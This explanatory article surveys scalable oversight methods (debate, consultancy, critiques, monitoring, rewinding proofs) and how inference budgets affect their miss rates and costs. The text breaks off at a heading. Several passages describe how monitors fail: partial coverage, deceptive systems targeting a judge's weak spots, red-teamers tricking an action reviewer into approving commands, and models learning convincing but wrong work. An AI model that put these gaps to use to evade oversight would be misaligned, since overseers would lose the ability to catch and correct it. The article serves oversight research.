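# How inference budgets affect the reliability of scalable oversight

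## What an oversight budget pays for

Scalable oversight is a family of methods that let a weaker or slower overseer check the work of a more capable AI system. The overseer may be a person, a smaller AI model, or both. AI developers use these checks during training, when the overseer's verdicts serve as rewards the model learns from, and after deployment, when the overseer decides whether to accept an answer, a code change or an action on a computer. Inference means running a trained model, and a check's inference budget limits the computation and human attention that go into it. A developer with a small budget might let two models argue for one round instead of six, cap how long a judge may reason, or read only part of what a system does. The savings are easier to measure than the resulting errors, because a check with a small budget can keep a respectable average score while missing the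 cases it is meant to catch.

### Why direct checking runs out

Some work is too long for people to review thoroughly, including the growing output of AI coding systems described in *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2025). By October 2025, OpenAI's automated reviewer was handling more than 100,000 outside pull requests (proposed changes to a body of code) every day.

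Other work is too hard for a person to evaluate. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018) gives several reasons. The material may be highly technical, like machine code, or highly complex, like a corporate network, or the effects may arrive late, as when someone releases a new gene into an ecosystem. Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, add that an answer can contain a flaw too subtle for a human to notice. A second model could point out the flaw, but its objection may also contain a flaw that the human cannot see, and so on.

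A careless check also does damage in training. Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022) write in *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* that a model whose evaluator does not look closely may learn to produce work that looks good but is systematically wrong. Their remedy, like most in this field, assumes that judging work is easier than producing it. For example, confirming a bug that somebody has pointed out takes less skill than finding it.

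### The main protocols

In **judge-mediated debate**, two models argue before a separate judge, who decides which claim is right. Irving and colleagues designed it as a zero-sum game and based it on the claim that lying is harder than refuting a lie. In their example, the debaters argue about where someone should go on holiday. Alice proposes Alaska, and Bob proposes Bali, which sounds warmer. Alice replies that the traveller's passport will not arrive in time for Bali, and Bob answers that an expedited passport takes two weeks. A judge would pick Bali after two statements, Alaska after three, and Bali again after four. Under their proposal, the debate therefore ends when one debater has nothing left that could change the judge's mind, not when the judge feels sure. Later experiments use fixed lengths instead. In *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, Kenton, Siegel and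 colleagues (2024) gave two debaters opposite answers and three rounds by default. In the simultaneous version, each debater sees only the speeches from earlier rounds.

In **consultancy**, the baseline for debate, one model argues for an answer before the judge with no opponent. Kenton and colleagues made the consultant defend the wrong answer half the time, which makes consultancy easy to beat. In open consultancy, the model argues for whichever answer it would itself give. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, prefer this version as a comparison because the consultant lacks an opponent but doesn't have to argue for something false. In their debates, which are also open, a proposer writes a solution and a critic chooses whether to agree with it.

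A **critique** is a written comment that points out a fault in a piece of work. In one example from Saunders and colleagues' paper, a model's summary set a story in a medieval kingdom, and the critique noted that the setting is a video game. People given critiques found about 50 per cent more faults in summaries, and 50 per cent more of the intended faults in summaries that human writers had made deliberately misleading. McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, trained critic models that caught more bugs than paid human reviewers but also reported bugs that did not exist. Teams of a person and a critic caught about as many bugs as the critic alone and reported fewer nonexistent ones.

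**Recursive reward modelling** trains AI assistants on easier subtasks so that they can help evaluate a harder task, and repeats this level by level. The 2018 proposal gives the example of training a model to write a fantasy novel. Reading every draft would be too much work for a human evaluator, so assistants summarise the plot, check the grammar and trace how the characters develop, and the human uses their reports to judge the novel. The assistants learn their narrower tasks from human feedback in the same way. The proposal leaves open whether an assistant's small errors grow into larger ones at the next level. The compute required can also grow, since each evaluation may require several smaller ones.

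**Monitoring** uses a model or classifier to read another model's inputs, outputs or reasoning and score them for harm. Many monitors read the chain of thought, which is the reasoning a model writes before it answers. *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations* (Guan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) calls the ability to catch misbehaviour there an important part of OpenAI's safety strategy. Other monitors judge actions. OpenAI's Auto-review is a separate agent that takes a human's place in approving or denying certain steps by Codex, the company's coding agent (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026, *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*).

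The sixth arrangement, **multi-agent discussion**, is often confusingly called "multi-agent debate". Several models exchange answers and settle on one by agreement or vote, with no separate judge. In the usual form, described in *Debate or Vote* (Choi, Zhu and Li, 2025), each model answers alone, reads its peers' answers and revises, repeating this for a fixed number of rounds before a majority vote. These experiments measure whether a group answers a question correctly, not whether a weaker overseer can catch a stronger system's mistake. They can still provide a good deal of evidence about token use, diminishing returns and false agreement, provided the comparison is fair and accounts for the part of any gain that may come just from asking several times. When Choi and colleagues tested five copies of a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, on seven benchmarks, a vote on the first answers averaged 76.9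 per cent, while the best of their discussion formats reached 73.8.

### The parts of a budget and who pays

Rounds are the exchanges in a debate or discussion. Each extra round requires another speech from every overseen model and more reading time from the judge. Tokens are a smaller unit. They are the words and word fragments that language models process when reading, reasoning privately and writing.

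Reading can also crowd out thinking. Nguyen, Gupta and Le (2026), in *Think More or Read More?*, study models that have one fixed window for everything. If the window holds W tokens, the question and the other models' messages take up H, and fixed overhead takes c, then the room left for reasoning is

g = W − H − c.

Every message a model reads leaves less room in its context window for reasoning. Overflowing the window is worse, because the model may return an empty reply. *Beyond Symmetric Agents* (Ferreira, Liu and Zheng, 2026) found that long discussion transcripts sometimes overflowed the window without warning, and the empty replies were counted as wrong answers. Discussion had appeared to score 1.8 points below independent sampling, but the two tied once this budget error was corrected.

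A verifier call is one query by the overseer to a trusted source of truth, such as a human, a document or a stronger checker. Each call uses part of the oversight budget, and formal proofs about debate often count little else. *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (Zhang, Foster and Sedoc, 2026) gives an everyday example in which a model claims that a conference timetable has no clashes, and the organiser, who cannot check every entry, looks up a few in the original records.

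Coverage is the share of a system's activity that a monitor reads, and it is usually the first part of an oversight budget that a developer cuts. Trębacz and colleagues illustrate it with a snapshot of 10,000 Codex actions inside OpenAI, where the monitor was called Auto-review. 9,280 of the actions stayed within a sandbox, a restricted area where the agent may act without permission, and Auto-review read none of them. It read the other 720, approving 713 and denying 7. After four of the denials the agent found a safer route, and after the other three it stopped to ask the user. Auto-review's coverage was thus 7.2 per cent, and a human had to step in for three of the 10,000 actions. The sandbox provides some protection against the unread actions, but Trębacz and colleagues warn that a model could misbehave inside it without being seen by the reviewer.

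Oversight slows the overseen system and whoever is waiting for its work. People respond to the delay in ways that undo the oversight. When commands needed manual approval, some OpenAI users switched to a mode with no sandbox, and a sizeable minority wrote rules that let through any command beginning with "python".

Human review is the scarcest item, and the overseer pays for that as well. Irving and colleagues proposed to save it by training a model to predict the human judge's verdicts, so that people judge only some of the debates. OpenAI's code reviewer economises differently, by keeping quiet unless a comment is likely to be worth somebody's time. Its designers want comments that maximise

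P(correct) × C(saved) − C(human verification) − P(incorrect) × C(false alarm),

where P is a probability and C a cost. They accepted that the reviewer would find somewhat fewer bugs in return for comments that engineers trust.

The same company often pays for both the models being checked and the checking, and its tokens are billed the same way for either use. How it divides the budget still matters, because extra spending on debaters produces more argument from systems that nobody yet trusts, and that argument helps only as far as the judge can use it.

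### What a longer debate costs

Suppose two debaters speak simultaneously for R rounds, with s tokens in each speech, and each rereads all earlier speeches before speaking again. Together they write 2Rs tokens. Before round r the record holds 2(r − 1) speeches, so each debater rereads 2(r − 1)s tokens. Summed over all the rounds, that comes to sR(R − 1) for one debater and 2sR(R − 1) for both. The judge reads the finished transcript once, which takes 2Rs. With speeches of 500 tokens:

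| Rounds | Debaters write | Debaters reread | Judge reads | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 0 | 1,000 | 2,000 |
| 3 | 3,000 | 6,000 | 3,000 | 12,000 |
| 6 | 6,000 | 30,000 | 6,000 | 42,000 |

The calculation leaves out the question text, any private reasoning by the debaters or the judge, and caching, which reuses earlier computation so that rereading takes less compute.

Going from three rounds to six doubles the debaters' writing and the judge's reading, but multiplies the debaters' rereading by five. Extra rounds are therefore more practical for a developer who is short of judge time than for one who is short of computing power. If each debater rereads only the two speeches from the previous round, six rounds require 10,000 tokens of rereading instead of 30,000, but a debater can no longer catch an opponent contradicting an opening speech. The amount of rereading grows similarly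 when a monitor rereads an agent's whole history after each action.

Ferreira and colleagues compared a three-round discussion among three models with a vote among nine independent answers. The models wrote almost the same number of tokens under both methods, but the discussion used 3.4 times as many tokens in total, mostly because the models reread each other's messages, and it took 1.6 times as long.

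### Reliability is more than accuracy

Accuracy, the share of verdicts that are right, is a poor measure of an overseer when most work is sound. If 50 of 1,000 answers are wrong, an overseer that accepts everything is 95 per cent accurate but catches none of the wrong answers. Almost anyone would prefer an overseer that catches 40 of the 50 wrong answers and mistakenly rejects 95 of the 950 good ones, even though its accuracy is only 89.5 per cent.

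These overseers also differ in their miss and false alarm rates. The miss rate, the share of bad cases that the overseer accepts or fails to flag, is 100 per cent for the first and 20 per cent for the second. The false alarm rate, the share of good cases that it wrongly rejects or flags, is zero for the first and 10 per cent for the second. Papers on monitoring often report recall, which is one minus the miss rate. Elasky and colleagues use "false positive" for a judge's endorsement of a wrong answer, which is a miss here. They treat misses as the more serious error in training, because a miss rewards bad reasoning whereas a false alarm only withholds a reward. Where debate helped their judges, it cut misses by 7 to 10 percentage points and left false alarms roughly unchanged.

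A monitor's miss rate depends on how many of the bad cases it reads, as well as how many of those it catches. If it reads a fraction v of the bad cases and catches a fraction r of those, its overall miss rate is 1 − vr. A monitor with 90 per cent recall that reads half of the bad cases therefore misses 55 per cent of them. Published recall figures usually measure only r. For example, Auto-review denied 90.3 per cent of synthetic cases in which an over-eager agent did something harmful, but that figure covers only actions that reached the reviewer.

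Additional checks can reduce misses (false claims accepted) but increase false alarms (true claims rejected). The protocol of Zhang and colleagues accepts a claim only if it passes every check in a series. More checks make a false claim less likely to survive, but they also give the reviewer more chances to fail a true one by mistake. If each check has a 98 per cent chance of going right, a true claim that needs twenty passes is guaranteed only about a 67 per cent chance of acceptance. The protocol also rejects any claim still undecided when the budget runs out, so a tight budget causes more false alarms. A system that approved undecided claims by default would have more misses instead.

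All of these rates depend on what the overseer faces, and an overseer that copes with honest mistakes may fail against a system that tries to mislead it. A good average on a test set doesn't rule this out, because a deceptive system can seek out the cases where the overseer is weak. Zhang and colleagues instead ask for a limit on false acceptance that holds whatever the model does. In the timetable example, suppose the organiser picks one of J requirements at random and compares it correctly with the records. If the timetable contains a clash, the check exposes it with probability at least 1/J, however persuasive the model is. This guarantee is weak when J is large, but few real checks have anything similar. People and AI systems assigned to attack Auto-review found ways to trick it into approving commands, and its makers say it offers no protection against a model that hides its intentions.

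### How to read a cost-accuracy curve

A cost-accuracy curve plots a measure of reliability against spending on the check. The slope at a given point shows what a little more money would buy there. Nguyen and colleagues found an S-shape when they capped the length of a single model's reasoning. Accuracy stayed near zero while the cap was too short for a solution, climbed steeply around the length that a solution needs, and then levelled off. They fit it with

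accuracy = p × g^κ / (g^κ + g₀^κ),

where g is the number of tokens allowed, p the ceiling, g₀ the budget at which the model reaches half its ceiling, and κ the steepness of the climb. On the flat top a developer can halve the budget and lose almost nothing. On the steep part the same saving can ruin the check, and the average over many tasks may conceal which tasks sit where.

A method can look more efficient when its accuracy is plotted against rounds instead of total tokens. In Ferreira and colleagues' tests of mixed teams, accuracy rose from 84.6 per cent after one round to 87.2 after two, then stayed between 87.0 and 87.5 from the third round to the fifth. The plateau is much longer when plotted against total tokens, because later rounds involve more rereading. A fair comparison between two methods also requires equal compute for both, which equal numbers of written answers do not ensure.

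The choice of what to measure on the vertical axis needs the same care. Trębacz and colleagues varied the budget of OpenAI's code reviewer and measured its recall on bugs that people had already confirmed. Even with a small fraction of the tokens used to write the code, the reviewer found a large share of the serious bugs. A larger budget mostly reduced false alarms, which recall does not measure. The test counted only known bugs, so it could not credit or penalise anything new that the reviewer found. As the budget shrank, recall fell faster on code written by a model than on code written by a person. A developer who set the budget from the curve for human-written code would therefore be too optimistic about machine-written code, which is the kind that most needs an automatic reviewer.

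### Three views of small budgets

Some researchers conclude that a few well-chosen checks are enough, because competing models can direct a limited judge to the one point that decides a dispute. Others conclude that small budgets hide failures, because a short or partial check can look accurate on average while missing rare, subtle or deliberately concealed faults. A third view is that the overseer's ability matters more than its budget, because extra rounds and tokens do little to help a judge that cannot recognise a good objection or does not verify it.

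## The view that a few well-chosen checks are enough

The case for small budgets comes mainly from complexity theory, which studies how much time, memory or interaction a problem requires. In *Probabilistic Debate Systems*, Condon, Feigenbaum and colleagues (1995) imagined two candidates debating in front of a voter who has time for only a few bits (yes-or-no symbols) of what they say. They proved that the voter can still tell who won if the candidates choose the right format. Later theorists replaced the candidates with AI models and the voter with a human judge. Searching a long piece of work for a mistake takes a lot of effort, so most of their results rely on the judge leaving the search to an opponent who gains by exposing the mistake.

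### Why one line of argument can settle a large question

Irving and colleagues treat the judge as an algorithm, H, that runs in polynomial time, which means that its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length. Alone, H can answer only fairly easy questions. If a model may first show H a piece of evidence x, H can also settle questions whose solutions are hard to find but easy to check. If a second model may then reply with y, H can settle questions of the form

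there is an x such that, for every y, H(q, x, y) accepts,

where q is the question. Each further turn adds another "there is" or "for every". When the number of turns may grow polynomially with the length of the question, perfect play settles every problem in PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. (A fixed cap on the number of turns gives up much of this power, as far as theorists know.)

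Suppose, for example, that Alice claims to know how many primes there are below 2^20, about a million. She must also say how many lie in the lower half of the range. If her total is wrong, her count for at least one half is wrong too, and Bob picks that half. Alice splits it again, Bob picks again, and after twenty splits they disagree about a single number. The judge only has to add and subtract along the way, then test whether that number is prime. Doubling the range adds one more split.

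The full justification for Alice's total covers a million numbers, and the judge sees only one path through them. That path is good evidence only because Bob chose it. If he couldn't tell which half was wrong, he would have to guess, and the judge could accept a false total. The 2018 proof avoids this difficulty by assuming that both debaters have unlimited computing power.

Sometimes the threat of a check is enough. Irving and colleagues built a website where two people, Alice and Bob, argue about whether a hidden photograph shows a cat or a dog, and each may reveal one pixel to the judge. When Alice states the colour of a pixel, Bob can reveal that pixel if she is lying. If he doesn't, he in effect admits that she is right. The debaters can therefore discuss many pixels while revealing almost none. In informal games, players found lying extremely difficult, although nobody tested this formally.

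### What happened when debaters chose the pixels

The 2018 paper also describes an experiment in which software played every role. It used MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. Two debaters saw the whole image, and one argued for the correct digit while the other argued for a wrong one. They took turns revealing pixels to the judge, a small neural network that saw only those pixels. A debater could not lie about a pixel but could choose a misleading one. The table gives the percentage of images for which the judge chose the right digit.

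| Pixels revealed | Judge alone, random pixels | Debate, liar may change its claim | Debate, claims fixed in advance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 48.2 | 59.7 | 85.2 |
| 6 | 59.4 | 74.4 | 88.9 |

The judge was far more accurate with four pixels from debaters who had committed to their claims in advance than with six random pixels. Increasing the number of pixels from four to six raised accuracy by only 3.7 percentage points when the debaters had committed to their claims, compared with 11.2 for the judge alone and 14.7 for a debate in which the liar could change its claim. With four pixels, requiring the liar to commit to a claim raised accuracy by 25.5 points. A developer who had tested only debates without this requirement would have concluded that the judge needed a bigger budget, when changing the rules would have helped more.

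The test was fairly hard for the honest debater. For each image, the researchers ran a separate game for each of the nine wrong digits, and the liar won the image if any of the nine lies succeeded. The setting was generous in other ways. One debater was always honest, and both debaters had a large budget even though the judge's was tiny, choosing each move by simulating 10,000 continuations with full access to the judge.

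The errors also followed a pattern that the average did not show. With random pixels, the judge's mistakes were spread fairly widely over the digits. In debate, successful lies clustered on 8 and 9, and it was particularly easy to pass off a 5 as an 8 or a 4 as a 9. This is probably because debaters could reveal only pixels with ink. An honest debater could have ruled out an 8 by pointing to a blank spot where an 8 has a stroke, but the rules did not allow it. Revealing more inked pixels would not supply that evidence.

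### Limiting the honest debater's work

Assuming unlimited computing power is awkward for a method meant for real models, because an honest debater might know the right answer but be able to defend it only through a brute-force search that no real system could finish. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2024) removes this assumption for the honest side. If a problem takes T steps to solve, the honest debater needs on the order of T log T steps to solve it and win the debate, even against a dishonest debater with unlimited power. "Doubly-efficient" means that both the honest debater and the judge work within limits.

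Some proponents of this view model human judgement as an oracle, a black box that answers queries but whose workings nobody can inspect. The classical theorems about checking a computation with little effort need an exact mathematical description of the task, so they fail when the task includes queries to a black box. For example, no exact description exists of what makes a contract clause fair. Having two debaters compete makes it possible to check such tasks with little effort anyway.

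In the basic protocol, Alice writes out every step of her work, including her predictions of what a person would say wherever the task calls for a judgement. Bob names one step that he considers wrong. The judge checks only that step, asking a person if necessary. The number of human judgements is therefore constant, so a thousand-page contract needs no more of them than a ten-page one. A person supplies these judgements only during training. Once the system is in use, the developer trusts Alice's answer unless Bob objects.

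People disagree, so a second protocol treats judgements as random. In one of the paper's examples, Alice is reviewing research on caffeine and learning, and she leaves out a study as flawed, estimating that three quarters of people would agree. If Bob disputes this estimate, the judge puts the question to many raters and compares their answers with it. The number of ratings grows with K², where K measures how sensitive the final result is to small errors in the judgements. If no judgement's probability shifts by more than one percentage point, the probability of the final result shifts by at most K points. K is low when the result is an average, but when the result depends on whether the number of "yes" answers is odd or even, K is so high that the protocol saves nothing.

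A constant can still be enormous. The printed protocol sets d = 150K and asks for

r = 192 × d² × ln 100

ratings of the disputed step. With K = 1, that is about 20 million, because the judge must measure the share of raters who agree with Alice to within 1/600. At a minute per rating, one dispute would take more than 160 years of full-time work. The honest debater's task is also heavy. In a computation of a million steps, it would simulate about 80 million judgements at every step that called for one. *Stochastic doubly-efficient debate formalization*, a version of the proof that a computer can check, uses different constants, so 20 million is not a minimum. Still, a bound that does not grow with the task may be well beyond any real budget.

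### Counting the bits a judge reads

*Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) measures the judge's effort with Debate Query Complexity. This is the smallest number of bits the judge must read, from the question and the debate together, to be sure of reaching the right verdict when one debater is honest and plays well.

Their main technique is cross-examination. The task is to evaluate a Boolean circuit, a computation built from gates that each take one or two bits and output one. An AND gate, for example, outputs 1 only if both its inputs are 1. Alice says the circuit's final output is 0, and Bob says it is 1.

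1. Alice writes down the value of every gate in the circuit.
2. Bob points to one gate whose value does not follow from its inputs. If Alice has written 1 for the final gate, contradicting her own claim, he can point to that instead.
3. The judge reads the number of the gate that Bob chose. Picking out one gate among s takes log2(s) bits.
4. The judge reads Alice's value for that gate and the values of its two inputs, which takes three more bits, and checks them against the rule for that type of gate.

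The protocol works because a false claim needs a false step. If the true output is 1 and every gate followed correctly from its inputs, Alice's final gate would also show 1. To finish with 0 she must have written a wrong value somewhere, and Bob can point to it. If her claim is true and she has filled in the gates correctly, he has nothing to point to. The judge therefore reads

log2(size) + 3

bits, where size is the number of gates. For a circuit of 2^20 gates, or 1,048,576, this is 20 + 3 = 23 bits. For 2^30 gates, about a billion, it is 33.

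Twenty of the 23 bits only identify which step to check, and the judge checks just that step. The 2024 paper counts only human judgements and gets a constant, while the 2026 paper also counts the bits that identify the step and gets a logarithm.

The same technique extends to much harder problems. The judge's decision at the end of any debate is itself a computation, so Alice can write it out gate by gate, Bob can point to an error, and the judge can check one gate instead of working through the whole debate. If the judge's original computation had m gates, the new judge reads log2(m) + 3 bits. Brown-Cohen and colleagues use this to prove that the problems a judge can settle by reading a number of bits proportional to log n, where n is the length of the question, are exactly those in PSPACE/poly. This class extends PSPACE by giving the computer a hint of polynomial length that depends only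 on n. The proof in the other direction uses the fact that a judge who reads so few bits has only polynomially many possible places to look, so a table of polynomial size can describe everything the judge might do.

No protocol can do much better than a logarithm. Each bit that the judge reads can send the judge to one of two places next, so ℓ bits allow for fewer than 2^ℓ possible places. If the answer depends on every bit of the question, the judge must be able to reach all n of them, and ℓ must be at least log2(n). For a question of a million bits this means about 20. Letting the judge choose at random saves at most three bits, even if the judge may be wrong a third of the time. (The voter in the 1995 result needs only a constant number of bits because that count covers the debate and leaves out the question.)

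The 2026 paper concludes that a question of a million bits requires only around 20 queries, however complex the problem. That figure is too low, since 20 is the minimum, and the protocol reads 63 bits if the original judge's computation takes n³ gates. This is still very few, but a more serious problem is that the number of bits doesn't measure human effort. Anyone can check a gate by applying a simple rule, while an expert may need an hour to assess one step in a legal argument. When the judge is a person or a large language model, there is also no known circuit of the judge's reasoning for Alice to write out, and the paper lists that case among its open problems.

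### Checking one model without a truthful opponent

All of these protocols need one truthful debater. In *How to Avoid Debate*, Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026) doubt that developers can count on this, or on the two models being equally able. They ask whether a single untrusted model could prove its answer to a weak judge. It cannot always do so, because if an answer depends on every one of a million human judgements being right, a judge without a truthful helper has to check all of them.

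Chen and colleagues therefore restrict themselves to robust computations. A computation is ε-robust if its output stays the same when up to a fraction ε of the oracle's answers change. With ε = 0.1, for example, any tenth of the human judgements could be wrong without affecting the result. They consider this a natural condition, because people make mistakes anyway and a result that depends on a few of their answers is not very meaningful. Developers can also make a computation more robust, for instance by asking several people and taking the majority answer.

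Guan, Kalai and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding*, make such proofs more efficient by letting the judge save a model's state and restore it later, which is not possible with a person. In their rewindable interactive proofs, the model under examination, called the prover, first computes a complete record of its work, including an answer for every oracle query. The record is too long for the judge to read, so the judge asks for a few entries.

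Without rewinding, a dishonest prover could invent each entry to fit the ones it had already given. The judge prevents this by restoring the prover, before each question, to its state just after it fixed its record. The prover's reply can then depend only on that saved state and the current question, so it can do no better than a prover that wrote down the whole record before the questioning began.

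The judge uses these entries for two checks. A standard proof technique confirms that the recorded oracle answers really do lead to the claimed output. The judge then picks some of those answers at random and compares them with the real oracle. If the output is wrong, robustness implies that more than a fraction ε of the recorded answers must be wrong as well. Each random pick therefore has less than a 1 − ε chance of landing on a correct answer, and the chance that t picks all do so is at most

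(1 − ε)^t ≤ e^(−εt).

To bring this below a chosen error rate δ, the judge needs about ln(1/δ)/ε picks. The length of the computation does not appear in the formula.

Guan and colleagues tested the protocol using a classifier modelled on the 2018 MNIST judge as the oracle. Each circuit ran the classifier on many random six-pixel views of one image and output whether most of the views suggested a given digit. The circuits had between 2^8 (256) and 2^26 (about 67 million) oracle gates, each representing one query. The judge made a median of about 76 queries, and the median stayed between 74 and 80 at every circuit size. The chance of accepting a wrong output was at most about one in a trillion.

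For a small circuit of 2^8 gates, checking took nearly 7,000 times as long as running the circuit directly. Checking became faster than direct evaluation at about seven million oracle gates, and at 67 million it took about an eighth of the time. The prover took roughly 60 times as long as direct evaluation. These timings probably understate the benefit, because both methods looked up the classifier's answers in a precomputed table. If every answer required a fresh call to a model or a person, checking would be faster than direct evaluation on much smaller circuits, and the prover would be less slow by comparison.

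The judge needed few queries largely because of the choice of task. The median robustness was between 0.30 and 0.32, so nearly a third of the answers could change without affecting the result. With ε = 0.01, the judge would need about 2,800 queries to keep the same error rate, and with ε = 0.001, about 28,000. Guan and colleagues also selected 50 images whose smallest circuits were robust enough. They acknowledge that a judge could have estimated these majorities without a prover, from a similar number of random views. The protocol becomes necessary when a computation processes the answers further or uses early answers to choose later queries, and these circuits did neither.

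Robustness also excludes some of the cases that matter most in safety. The 2024 paper cites, as motivation, contracts in which a misplaced comma cost millions. Suppose a contract has 10,000 passages, and the question is whether all of them are sound. One bad passage changes the answer, so ε is below 1/10,000 and the judge has to check every passage. Asking three people about each passage guards against their mistakes but doesn't make a bad passage easier to find. Debate suits this problem better, because an opponent who notices the bad passage can point the judge straight to it.

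The proof also assumes that the oracle is consistent, but people sometimes answer inconsistently. The judge rejects the prover if a single sampled answer disagrees with the oracle. If people gave an unexpected answer 2 per cent of the time, an honest prover would pass all 76 comparisons in about 22 per cent of cases. A practical version would have to tolerate some disagreement, so it would need more samples to distinguish honest provers from dishonest ones.

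Rewinding requires complete control of the prover. The guarantee disappears if a dishonest prover can use any storage that the judge does not rewind, because it could record earlier questions there. A developer can manage this for a model that only produces text on the developer's own machines. For an agent that edits files, the developer would have to restore the files too, and nobody can rewind a message that the agent has posted to an outside website. Guan and colleagues also don't count the work of saving and restoring, although with a real model each restore means copying its state.

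### What the small counts leave out

None of these results makes the total work of oversight small. In the circuit example, the judge reads 23 bits, but Alice writes more than a million and Bob has to check them. If each gate were a reasoning step of 50 tokens, Alice would write about 52 million tokens and Bob would read as many. Debate Query Complexity does not count this work and puts no limit on the debaters' computing power. Drucker's *Efficient Probabilistically Checkable Debates* gives debates whose length is nearly proportional to the size of the underlying circuits, while the judge still reads a constant number of bits. The transcript still grows with the task, so the theory is most useful to a developer whose main constraint is expert time.

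The judge also relies on the opponent to do its larger share of the work well. If Bob overlooks a wrong gate, the judge never looks at it. If a critic misses 10 per cent of serious flaws, the whole system misses at least 10 per cent, however careful the judge is. Two copies of one model are likely to overlook some of the same things. Even an honest and able critic may detect that an argument is wrong without being able to locate the flaw, if its opponent has hidden it well.

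Finally, the judge's one check has to be right, because a debate that narrows a dispute to a single step offers no other evidence to outweigh a mistake. The debaters influence which step the judge sees, and a judge who would assess 99 per cent of a million possible steps correctly would still be wrong on 10,000. A dishonest Alice can try to put her false step among those 10,000, and a dishonest Bob can point to a true step that the judge is likely to reject. Irving and colleagues worry about such errors in human judges, because people tend to assess an argument by whether they already believe its conclusion. They suggest taking a majority vote among several judges, which would help with careless errors but not with a prejudice that most of the judges share. The 2024 paper leaves open whether its guarantees can hold if the oracle answers some queries wrongly, and the 2026 paper leaves open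 whether debates between real language models need as few queries as the theory predicts.

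## The view that small budgets hide failures

A short check works if somebody exposes the decisive flaw before the budget runs out and the judge rules on it correctly. The argument against small budgets is that developers often can't tell when a check has stopped working. No single author makes the whole argument, which combines a result about capped debates, statistical work on rare failures and misplaced confidence, and an experiment on a robot whose remaining failures became harder to spot as it improved. Some of the researchers who did this work favour small-budget checks and were trying to improve them.

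### A flaw one reply too deep

Irving and colleagues match each fixed number of turns in a debate to a level of the polynomial hierarchy, a nested series of problem classes in complexity theory.

| Turns | Questions the judge can settle | Class |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | H(q) accepts | P |
| 1 | there is an x such that H(q, x) accepts | NP |
| 2 | there is an x such that, for every y, H(q, x, y) accepts | Σ₂P |
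| n | n clauses, alternating "there is" and "for every" | ΣₙP |
| Grows with the question | polynomially many such clauses | PSPACE |

Most theorists believe that each level contains problems that the level below does not, although nobody has proved it. If they are right, three-turn debates can't settle some questions that four-turn debates can. More capable debaters wouldn't change this, because the theory already assumes perfect play.

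Suppose Alice argues that a change to a hospital's records software is safe to install. Bob objects that it lets one function delete patient records without checking who asked. Alice replies that every part of the program that uses this function checks permissions first. The judge cannot read the whole program, so if the debate ends there, Alice's answer sounds complete and the judge approves the change. With another turn, Bob would have pointed out that the nightly clean-up script uses the function without checking permissions, which the judge could have confirmed by reading a few lines.

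A cap of two statements would have led to the right verdict here, so a slightly larger budget can also make a check worse. The cap also matters in training, which rewards whatever wins. A debater who is sure of having the last word can win with a false defence if refuting it would take one more turn.

Some questions need many turns even when nobody is hiding anything. In the dispute over the number of primes below 2^20, Alice and Bob needed twenty splits to reach a single number. After six, they would still disagree about a block of 16,384 numbers. Alice could instead give counts for 1,024 blocks at a time and finish in two rounds, with much longer speeches. But if the range ran to numbers with hundreds of digits, those lists would be too long to write.

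As a remedy, Irving and colleagues (2018) propose letting debaters admit ignorance if they can justify it. In a debate limited to 100 moves about who wins a long game, Alice may claim that the game will last too long to decide. The two then play it, with Bob trying to win quickly and Alice trying to hold out. If Bob hasn't won after 100 moves, Alice has shown that the limit was too short. Irving and colleagues concede that although a developer would notice if Alice pleaded ignorance all the time, the developer might not notice if she failed to do so when she should have and Bob was unable to point this out.

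Experiments so far have given little support to the worry about depth. When Elasky and colleagues removed the rebuttal rounds from their debates, they measured no change in the judge's performance. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026), an extra turn helped a deliberately weakened judge but not a standard one. These results are averages, however, and they are weak evidence about deep flaws unless the test questions contained such flaws. If two questions in a hundred depend on a fourth statement, a cap of three statements lowers accuracy by at most two percentage points, which researchers could easily mistake for noise in a small experiment.

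### What accuracy leaves out

Suppose a monitor reads 10,000 cases, of which 100 are harmful, and the developer replaces it with a cheaper one.

| | Original monitor | Cheaper monitor |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful cases missed, out of 100 | 10 | 20 |
| False alarms, out of 9,900 | 100 | 100 |
| Accuracy | 98.9% | 98.8% |

Accuracy drops by a tenth of a percentage point, but twice as many harmful cases get through. A trial on 1,000 ordinary cases would probably not reveal the change, even if someone counted the misses, because only about ten of those cases would be harmful and the expected number of misses would rise from one to two.

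Adding harmful cases to the test makes misses easier to count, but some scores, such as F1, then no longer describe real use. F1 combines recall with the share of alarms that are correct. The original monitor has an F1 of 0.62 on the 10,000 cases above, but would score 0.94 on a test set in which half the cases were harmful. Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi (2026), in *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark*, avoid F1 for this reason and report recall at a fixed limit on false alarms. On that measure, the two monitors score 90 and 80 per cent whatever share of the cases is harmful. The limit still has to suit the setting. Pramod and colleagues allow false alarms on up to 10 per cent of harmless cases, which here would mean up to 990 false alarms.

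AI systems with similar accuracy can also need different amounts of human review. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a comparison of two systems whose accuracy differed by 0.3 points when they worked alone. To reach a reliability target of 76 per cent, one needed people to review 39.2 per cent of its work and the other 29.6 per cent.

Some failures are so rare that an ordinary test will probably miss them. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, point out that evaluation sets contain hundreds or thousands of queries, while deployed models process billions a day. If one query in 100,000 produces dangerous instructions, a test of 1,000 queries has about a 1 per cent chance of revealing the problem, but a million queries in real use would produce about ten cases. The paper covers failures of the model itself, but the same arithmetic applies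 to an overseer's misses.

### Confident mistakes

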